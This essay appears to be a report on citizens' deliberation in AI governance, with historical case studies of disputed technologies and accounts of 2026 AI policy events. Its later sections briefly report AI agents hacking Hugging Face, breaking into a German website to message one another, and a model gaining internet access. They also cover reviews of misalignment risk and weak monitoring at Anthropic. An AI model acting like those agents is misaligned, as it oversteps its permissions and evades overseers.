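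Some reformers want to give citizens formal power. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates, and the federal government would use its purchases to encourage companies to adopt them. Companies could hardly ignore such a council, so they would try hard to influence the members' training and the pool of constitutions.

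### What AI tools add

Deliberation is slow and expensive partly because it relies on human moderators and mediators. Stanford's online platform already does part of their work. In Meta's forum it managed the queue of speakers in 166 small groups, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened if someone was rude. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an automated moderator can produce the effects found in face-to-face polls. If it can, a country could come closer to an old proposal by Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for the whole electorate to meet in small groups before a national election.

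The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher, is a system for helping groups find common ground, as a mediator would. Each member of a group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system produces a revised statement.

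Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* adds that the machine took seconds while human mediators took several minutes, so in principle it could serve very large groups.

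A preference of 56 per cent is modest, though impressive for something that takes seconds. The bigger problem for deliberation on AI risk is that a statement everyone endorses may not be true or useful. A group split between people who expect extinction and people who dismiss it might endorse only the kind of empty phrase Stix and Maas warned about. The machine also works with the opinions people bring, so it can't replace the briefing or the rival experts. It would help more if it recorded the strongest remaining disagreement as well as the common ground.

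*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to judge whether chatbots change people's minds for the better. It compares those changes with how opinion moved when people deliberated under Stanford's rules. 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. The models influenced people's opinions substantially, and on average in the same direction as four earlier deliberative polls had.

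This is reassuring about ordinary policy questions, and it could help outsiders detect a model that pushes people the other way. But it assumes that the polls moved people in a good direction. There is no such poll on catastrophe, so if a company's chatbot made users more or less afraid of AI, the benchmark could not show whether the change was for the better. People may also resist the tools. In a survey experiment, respondents were less willing to join a discussion facilitated by AI than one led by humans, and they expected its quality to be lower.

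### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In the August 2026 essay on giving everyday people a say, Landemore proposed using such tools to consult the world in three stages, at different speeds. AI companies would first ask hundreds of millions of their users what AI should and should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People from many countries would then improve the draft in live online discussions. Finally, citizens' assemblies and referendums in each country would feed into a global assembly, which could accept, amend or replace it. The result would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain weight over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

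She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. Chatbot users are not representative of humanity, and an investigation by The Economist found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries used for comparison. The AI companies would also control the software that summarises what people think of them. Later stages, if there is time for them, are meant to correct these faults.

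*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) appeared in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress. It describes two races, one between companies and another between the United States and China. American companies use the second race as an excuse not to slow down, saying that China would win if they did.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, a game named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter settles for it only after losing trust in the others. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. Many people instead regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better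 by racing whatever the other does.

Invented numbers show what follows from this. They give the value to one country of each combination of choices:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 6, so the country should slow down if *q* is above 60 per cent. It needs good evidence that its rival is slowing down too, not a world government to force it. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification by independent evaluators inside the companies, and a witness whom all sides believe. A citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments might reassure a rival government, which evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't do.

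The argument depends on the 6 in the lower left of the table, which is the value a government places on a lead over a slower rival. If it valued that lead at 12 instead, it would race whatever its rival did, and no witness could change its mind, even by convincing it that the rival had slowed down. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma. A government will put a low value on the lead if it expects the race to end in disaster, and a high value if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. Which game the two countries are playing therefore depends on the same disagreement about risk that an assembly would have to deal with.

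The first official reactions did not fit the stag hunt well. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) relays reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and that the White House adviser David Sacks told companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Anthropic's chief executive had also called for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. Leaders may privately fear a danger they publicly call exaggerated, so these statements are not enough to show which game it is, but they do suggest that lack of trust is not the only obstacle.

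An assembly might help more by changing what leaders think is at stake than by verifying what happens in data centres, which its members couldn't inspect. They would rely on technical evaluators like everyone else. But if randomly chosen Americans and Chinese heard the same experts and both groups concluded that the race was too dangerous, leaders in each country would find it harder to claim that their people wanted to race. This would require China's government to allow a free lottery among its citizens and an open discussion afterwards. It would also require the American government to take seriously a body in which about 4% of members would be American if seats followed population.

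The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to random selection and organised deliberation, and should study the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. This objection is serious because the danger from AI may last decades, and assemblies are temporary. A party, a union or a campaign can keep up the pressure until a law passes and then watch how officials apply it. The two could work together if a lasting organisation took up an assembly's recommendations.

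The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants local assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become a regular part of international AI governance. In 2026 it began designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) reports that the campaign's supporters met in Geneva in July to plan links to the United Nations' Global Dialogue and the next international AI summit.

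That summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss assembly met for four days and published its report about three months later, so a modest assembly on catastrophic risk could still finish in time. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) names prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as the priorities. An assembly could discuss both without mentioning loss of control, so someone would have to ask it about catastrophic risk specifically.

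## Case studies of earlier disputed technologies

Nobody has yet held an assembly on AI catastrophe, but people have deliberated about other technologies that divided experts and might have caused grave harm. Enough time has passed to see how four of these disputes turned out. The dispute over recombinant DNA has two rows in the table because scientists deliberated first and citizens afterwards.

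| Case | Who deliberated | Whom the result bound | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Asilomar, 1975 | About 150 scientists | Laboratories with federal money | 7 months from the start of the moratorium |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, 1976–77 | Eight residents, then the city council | Everyone in the city | 7 months from the council's first vote |
| Nuclear power, Austria, 1978 | 3.2 million voters | The government | 5 months from the decision to hold a referendum |
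| Genetically modified crops, Britain, 2003 | Anyone who came, plus 77 recruits | Nobody | 9 months from the first meetings to the government's decision |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain, 2010–15 | Experts, members of the public, then Parliament | Fertility clinics | 5 years from the researchers' request |

### Scientists pause their own work

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have combined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another researcher, Robert Pollack, called him to object. Biologists did much of their work in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that tumour genes might get into the bacterium and endanger laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out and postponed the experiment.

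In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

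The following February, about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume the experiments they had stopped. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how awkward this was, because the scientists could hardly measure the danger without doing those experiments. Some wanted strict limits, and one virologist, Andrew Lewis, wrote his own minority report asking for them. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions being proposed. When Berg asked for a show of hands on the last morning, only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates.

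Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference could agree on rules for recombinant DNA research without agreeing on how risky it was. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed matching containment to the estimated danger, starting with strict rules and relaxing them as knowledge improved. They postponed the most dangerous experiments altogether and wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. This gave worried scientists the safeguards they wanted while letting more confident ones resume work. A day after the meeting, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

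The participants at Asilomar were well informed, and their conclusions took effect at once. But Berg had chosen them, and nearly all were specialists in the field. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation, which the meeting never formally discussed. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. The narrow guest list may also have affected which dangers the participants considered. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons but did not attend, would have helped the others understand that threat.

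### Eight residents of Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at P3, the second-strictest of four physical containment levels. Some of its biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, read about the dispute in a local newspaper and called public hearings. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council then voted 5 to 4 to halt the riskier experiments for three months and have a board review them.

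The city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who should sit on the board. In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two options. If he appointed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. If he appointed scientists, he would struggle to find any without a settled view, since a dispute among scientists was the reason for having a board. He therefore chose residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun from a local hospital and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

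None of them had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). They met twice a week for four months and heard scientists from both sides, much as a jury would. As novices facing rival experts, they had the problem Goldman described. But they did not have to decide which experts were right, because they could ask what precautions would make the research safe enough to go ahead if the worried scientists had a point.

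The board agreed unanimously to let the research proceed under the federal guidelines, with additions. The main addition required every P3 experiment to use a weakened strain, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. In February 1977 the council, which had earlier split 5 to 4, passed the rules by 9 to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous class of experiments and allowed the city to fine offenders $200 a day and close their laboratories.

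Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Meselson, who supported it, praised the board. Meselson's one reservation was that the precautions were strict enough for experiments a level higher. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city forbade research the federal rules allowed.

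Nobody has traced a public health crisis to recombinant DNA in the fifty years since, and within a few years most biologists thought the dangers were small. Fredrickson argues that calling the precautions unnecessary for this reason is unfair to the people at Asilomar, who had to decide without knowing how things would turn out. The same defence applies to the Cambridge board.

Cambridge's rules also did less harm to industry than their critics expected. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) uses company documents to follow two early biotechnology firms. Biogen considered several neighbouring towns in 1980 and chose Cambridge, partly because the fight there was over and the rules were known. The Genetics Institute first tried Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up on the site after about 200 residents came to a meeting and the city considered a ban. The rules were only part of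 Cambridge's attraction, since both firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Firms in California did well by choosing lenient towns. Still, strict local rules evidently didn't drive the industry out of Cambridge, where 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits.

Vellucci's motives had changed by 1982. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that before a public hearing that year, the mayor privately said he wanted the company's taxes and jobs and promised to attack it for show. The town had more experience with the technology by then, but it also had a financial reason to think it was safe.

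### A finished reactor and a popular chancellor

Austria put its dispute over nuclear power to a national vote. Work on a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, began in 1972, and by 1978 the plant was complete and licensed. Protests had been growing since 1975. House of Austrian History's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* names a geology professor, Alexander Tollmann, as leader of the main campaign against it. The government, the trade unions and industry supported the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky held a referendum on 5 November, expecting to win, but lost by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, according to *The year 1978*, a history of the plant.

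Voters could go to public discussions or read letters in the newspapers, but none had to hear the other side before voting. Many were also thinking about the future of Kreisky, a Social Democrat, because he had linked it to the result. The opposition People's Party had withdrawn its support for the plant in 1977, and *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* describes the campaign as an indirect confrontation between government and opposition. A People's Party supporter who did not fear the reactor could vote No in the hope of removing Kreisky.

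The margin was 29,469 votes, so the result would have been reversed if 14,735 people, fewer than one voter in 200, had changed from No to Yes. Party loyalty could easily have moved that many people, but so could many other factors, including the weather.

Party loyalty explains only part of the result, since people from every party joined the protests. Kreisky stayed in office despite the defeat, and six months later his party won the general election with a larger share of the vote than ever before. Evidently, many Austrians who opposed the reactor still wanted him as chancellor.

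The Zwentendorf referendum came very late. A vote in 1972 would have been about whether to build the plant at all. *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, says the strongest argument for Yes was that Austria couldn't waste the money it had already spent. This is the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when change has become expensive.

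It is hard to say whether Austria's voters chose well. Most reactors of that generation never had a serious accident, and Zwentendorf never ran, so nobody can know what the country avoided. The vote was binding, but politicians went on disputing nuclear power until the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Opposition to it became nearly universal among Austrians only after that accident.

### GM Nation?

The British government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. It kept the decision for itself but promised to consider lay people's views alongside its expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). The public meetings took place over about six weeks in June and July 2003, a timetable the Open University calls rushed and too late. A panel of scientists was reviewing the evidence at the same time but reported only after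 the meetings had ended. The results of large field trials, which tested whether GM crops harmed wildlife, came out in October. Participants therefore had to debate the risks without the two most useful pieces of evidence.

Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. Most were against GM crops. But people with strong views are more likely to give up an evening. Suppose that one person in five strongly opposes a technology and that these people are ten times as likely as others to take part. Their share of the participants would be

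$$\frac{0.2\times 10}{0.2\times 10+0.8\times 1}\approx 71\%$$

The organisers knew about this problem. They recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and divided them into ten groups, which each met twice, two weeks apart. These people also became more worried about the risks as they learned more, although they saw more possible benefits too. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes a survey of 1,363 people, chosen to match the British population, that researchers commissioned after the debate.

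Independent evaluators with behind-the-scenes access spent 12 months gathering data on almost every aspect of the British GM debate. After comparing the results, they concluded that the debate was an important experiment but had overstated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Because of this data, their criticism has better support than most complaints about public consultations.

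In March 2004 the British government rejected a general ban on GM crops. It approved one type of maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, which had been worse for wildlife in the trials. The company behind the maize soon withdrew it, saying the conditions of approval made it uneconomic. The decisions followed the field trials more closely than the public debate, although public hostility probably made the conditions stricter and the market less attractive. Twenty years later British farmers were still not growing GM crops commercially. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. People who objected to corporate control of farming could accept that finding and still oppose the crops.

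### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own. A mother with faulty mitochondria can pass on a serious disease. Doctors can avoid this by using healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, so the child has DNA from three people. Critics worried about unforeseen harm to the children and to later generations, since girls would pass the change on.

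Researchers in Newcastle asked the British government in 2010 to permit mitochondria replacement, and the government divided the question into parts. A panel of scientists reviewed safety in 2011, 2013 and 2014. An independent ethics body, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, reported in 2012 that the treatment would be ethical if it proved safe enough and families received proper information. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, asked the public whether the treatment was acceptable. It combined open meetings and a questionnaire with deliberative workshops and a representative survey, as Participedia records, so it did not depend only on people who volunteered their views. The HFEA's *Mitochondria replacement consultation advice for government* made no recommendation on whether to permit the treatment and left that choice to politicians.

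Some critics of mitochondrial replacement thought the evidence was still too thin. In Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondrial Replacement (Public Safety) Debate* (2014), a health minister had to deny that Parliament would "vote blind". During the final debate in the House of Lords, one speaker asked for a delay until scientists had finished their tests and could learn why China had banned one of the techniques. The expert panel had found nothing to suggest that the treatment was unsafe, but it wanted more research and long-term monitoring of the children born through it.

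In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the mitochondrial donation regulations by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* (2015). The parties let their members vote freely, so party loyalty mattered much less than at Zwentendorf. Parliament also did not have to settle the safety question permanently, because every clinic had to show the regulator that it could perform the treatment safely before receiving a licence.

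Humphris-Bach (2015), in *Public dialogue*, credits such consultation with helping governments make better decisions. But Humphris-Bach worked for Sciencewise, the programme that supported the dialogue on mitochondrial donation, and nobody can show that Parliament would have voted differently without it. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births from the technique, and none of the babies had mitochondrial disease. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from eight young children whether the technique has rare or late effects.

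### What the sheep farmers knew

All these processes relied on experts to describe the danger. After Chernobyl, British experts described one wrongly. Rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in May 1986, and in June the government banned the sale of sheep there for three weeks. The reasoning seemed sound. A lamb's caesium level halves about every 12 days once it stops taking in more. Officials had found lambs at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. After 21 days, those lambs should have been at

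$$1500\times 2^{-21/12}\approx 446$$

But the lambs kept taking in more caesium. The scientists had studied clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it, whereas the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where it stays available to the grass. The three-week ban became indefinite. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that restrictions initially covered about 9,000 British farms and that the last ended only in 2012.

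The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and his paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes an experiment in which scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Wynne argues that the farmers lost trust because officials spoke with false certainty and didn't admit their mistakes, not because the farmers misunderstood the science.

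*Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education of a book modelled on Wynne's study, notes that the local people in the book's cases had great difficulty with science and distrusted experts in general. This is compatible with Wynne's study, since the farmers were right about sheep but could not necessarily have corrected the error about caesium. The best results came when farmers and scientists worked together. Nisbet describes how farmers helped to take measurements and discussed them with scientists from a nearby institute, who admitted what they didn't know and earned the trust that the ministry had lost.

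Nurses, teachers and computer administrators may know things about how people use an AI system that its developers miss. A nurse may know, for instance, that colleagues on a night shift approve whatever the software recommends, so "human oversight" is only nominal. But nobody has such practical knowledge of a superintelligence.

### What four cases can prove

None of the four decisions led to the feared disaster, but this is weak evidence that disaster is unlikely in such disputes. If *p* is the chance that such a dispute ends in disaster, the chance of four in a row without one is (1 − *p*)⁴, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is 53 per cent. Even a random sample of four could therefore not rule out disaster in half of all such disputes, and these four are not a random sample. They come from three rich democracies, they left good records, and in two of them the country hardly used the technology.

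A single case can still refute a claim that something is impossible. The Cambridge case shows that eight people without research experience can hear rival scientists and write rules that both sides respect. It does not show how often this would happen, or that the rules prevented any harm. The public also seems to have had the most influence where someone with legal power had asked a fairly narrow question and was waiting for the answer, as in Cambridge and in the British decision on mitochondria. GM Nation? covered a broader question, and its sponsor had promised only to listen.

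### How AI differs

AI is advancing faster than any of these technologies did. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months, which is the time that passed between the call for a moratorium and Asilomar. The decision on mitochondria took five years. If AI agents kept improving at the same rate for five years, they would be completing tasks almost 400 times as long (2^(60/7) ≈ 380). A panel that reviewed the evidence in its first year would have studied systems that were obsolete by the time of the vote.

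The NIH paid for most of the DNA research and could withdraw its grants, but AI companies raise their own money. That could make AI harder to govern, even though only a few companies build the most capable systems, far fewer than the laboratories that paused in 1974. The biotechnology firms of the 1980s are a closer comparison. Federal guidelines did not bind them, but Cambridge could set conditions because they needed its building permits and sewers. A town has much less power over an AI company, which can train its model elsewhere and still sell it to the town's residents.

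Secrecy is another obstacle to public deliberation about AI. Sixteen journalists attended Asilomar, and the Cambridge board could ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. Citizens deliberating about frontier AI would need similar access to unreleased models and failed safety tests. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, and sometimes refusing also protects the public, because details of how a model helps someone make a weapon could help an attacker.

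Rivalry between states already limited what the scientists' moratorium could achieve in the 1970s. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, and one of them told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. But the Soviet Union was at the time building a vast secret biological weapons programme that drew on genetic engineering, and the moratorium could not restrain it. Scientists could also avoid local rules by working elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, did important gene-cloning experiments in Britain because he feared that the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would delay them. Governments and companies have much more to gain from a lead in AI than Gilbert had from a few months' head start.

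The largest difference between AI and earlier disputed technologies may be the chance to recover from a mistake. In 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to take water samples from the sewers and answer questions from city officials, but the bacteria were harmless and the company later expanded. Sceptics expect mistakes with AI to be correctable too, even if they are damaging or embarrassing, while worried researchers think that one mistake with a superintelligent system could be irreversible.

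The Asilomar method of starting with strict rules and relaxing them later works only if the first barriers hold. Biologists could weaken bacteria and count how many survived outside the laboratory. AI developers have no comparable figure for how often their safeguards would fail against a system more capable than the people overseeing it. Some researchers also fear that an advanced AI system would try to escape its safeguards, which weakened bacteria do not do.

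## Observation of AI policy-making in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" the automation of AI research, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their request was milder than that of the molecular biologists who, in 1974, asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the danger. The employees wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate one, so people who disagreed about the danger could sign together. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan similarly recommended that the government make low-regret preparations, although they were very uncertain whether anyone would need them.

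The alarm grew in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", but he signed an accord that month with Amodei and five other chief executives. The accord was voluntary and mostly about measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

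Observers can use these events to check whether public reasoning influences decision-makers, and whether it does so in time. They can date each statement, compare successive drafts of a bill and see who changed position. But they can't know what would have happened without the letter or Amodei's essay. OpenAI's agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face during the summer, AI had just settled the Navier–Stokes problem, an election was approaching, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these might explain why a politician or a chief executive spoke up, and the reasons people give in public may not be their real ones.

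### What Anthropic's reviewers saw and the public did not

A few companies hold most of the important information about frontier AI. In autumn 2026, the evaluation organisation METR gave the public a partial view of one of these companies.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read an internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders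 would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut their review but did neither.

METR had much better access for its next project, which lasted 11 weeks. Its researchers studied internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but considered that figure very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, as they disclosed at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

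Someone who followed only the models on sale could easily have missed the speed-up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it becomes clear only when the graph includes unreleased models, and even some specialists had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's public statements were not much help. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which the company added that a speed-up of more than twofold seemed plausible. One of the leading indicators in that version implied a figure of 1.97. METR's researchers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but their *Review of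 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In both the October and November reviews, the private evidence was more worrying than the public evidence. Two reviews of one company can't establish a pattern, and other companies may disclose less.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers move faster. This is a serious argument, since a company that fears a race has a reason to withhold information that would accelerate it. Withholding the information also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, as McCandlish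 acknowledged.

The redactions leave outsiders unable to discuss some of the questions that matter most for policy. METR's researchers saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though they were not confident, and Anthropic redacted their analysis of possible bottlenecks. Suppose a legislator has to choose between limiting the computing power companies use for AI research and making them wait before they use a new model to build the next one. The better choice depends on whether the speed-up comes mainly from more experiments or from more capable models. METR's researchers may have a well-founded opinion about that, but a citizens' assembly would have to take their word for it.

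Inspectors with confidential access could partly solve this problem, much as some parliamentary committees oversee secret services. They would need to be independent. METR accepts no payment for its assessments but relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Outsiders may also learn about accidents late. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the public heard about it in September, weeks after company officials did. An assembly that met over the summer would not have known about it.

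### The pace of legislation

Congress began work on a law before the September alarm. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft covering most areas of AI policy. They divided it into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They introduced the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In September, when the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, and called the process "frustratingly slow".

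Passing a law is only the first step. A later proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would give the government emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would start after 18 months. Meanwhile, the tasks that AI agents can complete have been doubling in length about every seven months. With a doubling time of *d* months, they grow over *t* months by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

The table applies this to an assembly and to two stages of legislation. The last column shows the growth if AI now advances twice as fast.

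| Stage | Time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Swiss assembly, from meeting to report | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| The June draft, from release to hoped-for vote | 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| The SAFE AI Act, from passage to most of its measures | 18 months | 5.9 times | 35 times |

The last column is only an illustration, because METR measured the speed-up on a different index and at one company. The table also leaves out the time spent planning the assembly. Still, compared with passing a federal law, an assembly looks much less slow than its critics suggest.

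Another reason to start with process rules is that they go out of date more slowly. A requirement that outsiders audit each company's newest model applies to whatever that model can do, while a rule that names a dangerous capability may be obsolete before it takes effect.

Governments can also act quickly without legislation. In June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). An order like this could stop a dangerous model in time, but officials can issue it without first hearing anyone else's reasons.

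California may offer a middle course. In November its governor proposed emergency shutdown orders, independent evaluators and the authority to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research done by AI. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state can act before Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree and no president can veto its laws. Wiblin also thinks any brake must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most, because AI may be able to build its own successors by the summer of 2027.

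After METR's November report, some people who fear a catastrophe decided it was too late for policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, called this premature and defeatist. A law passed after a first breakthrough could still limit how companies use it. But people who disagree about how fast AI will progress will also disagree about how much time there is for deliberation.

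### How much time did the pauses buy?

Companies can slow down without waiting for a law, and two did so in 2026. One was OpenAI, which in August announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

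On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. This experimental "waiting period" is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*. Amodei said that no incident had led to the delay in pretraining. Anthropic's decision is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's second pause that a company will slow down because of an argument.

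The six-week delay may have only a tiny effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's computer model to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The delay applies to one training run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. By January its researchers will have learned things they can use in the postponed run.

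Waiting periods look more effective in the same model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

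These estimates come from people who want a much longer halt, and they depend on the project's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay, but even an effect three times as large would be little more than a week.

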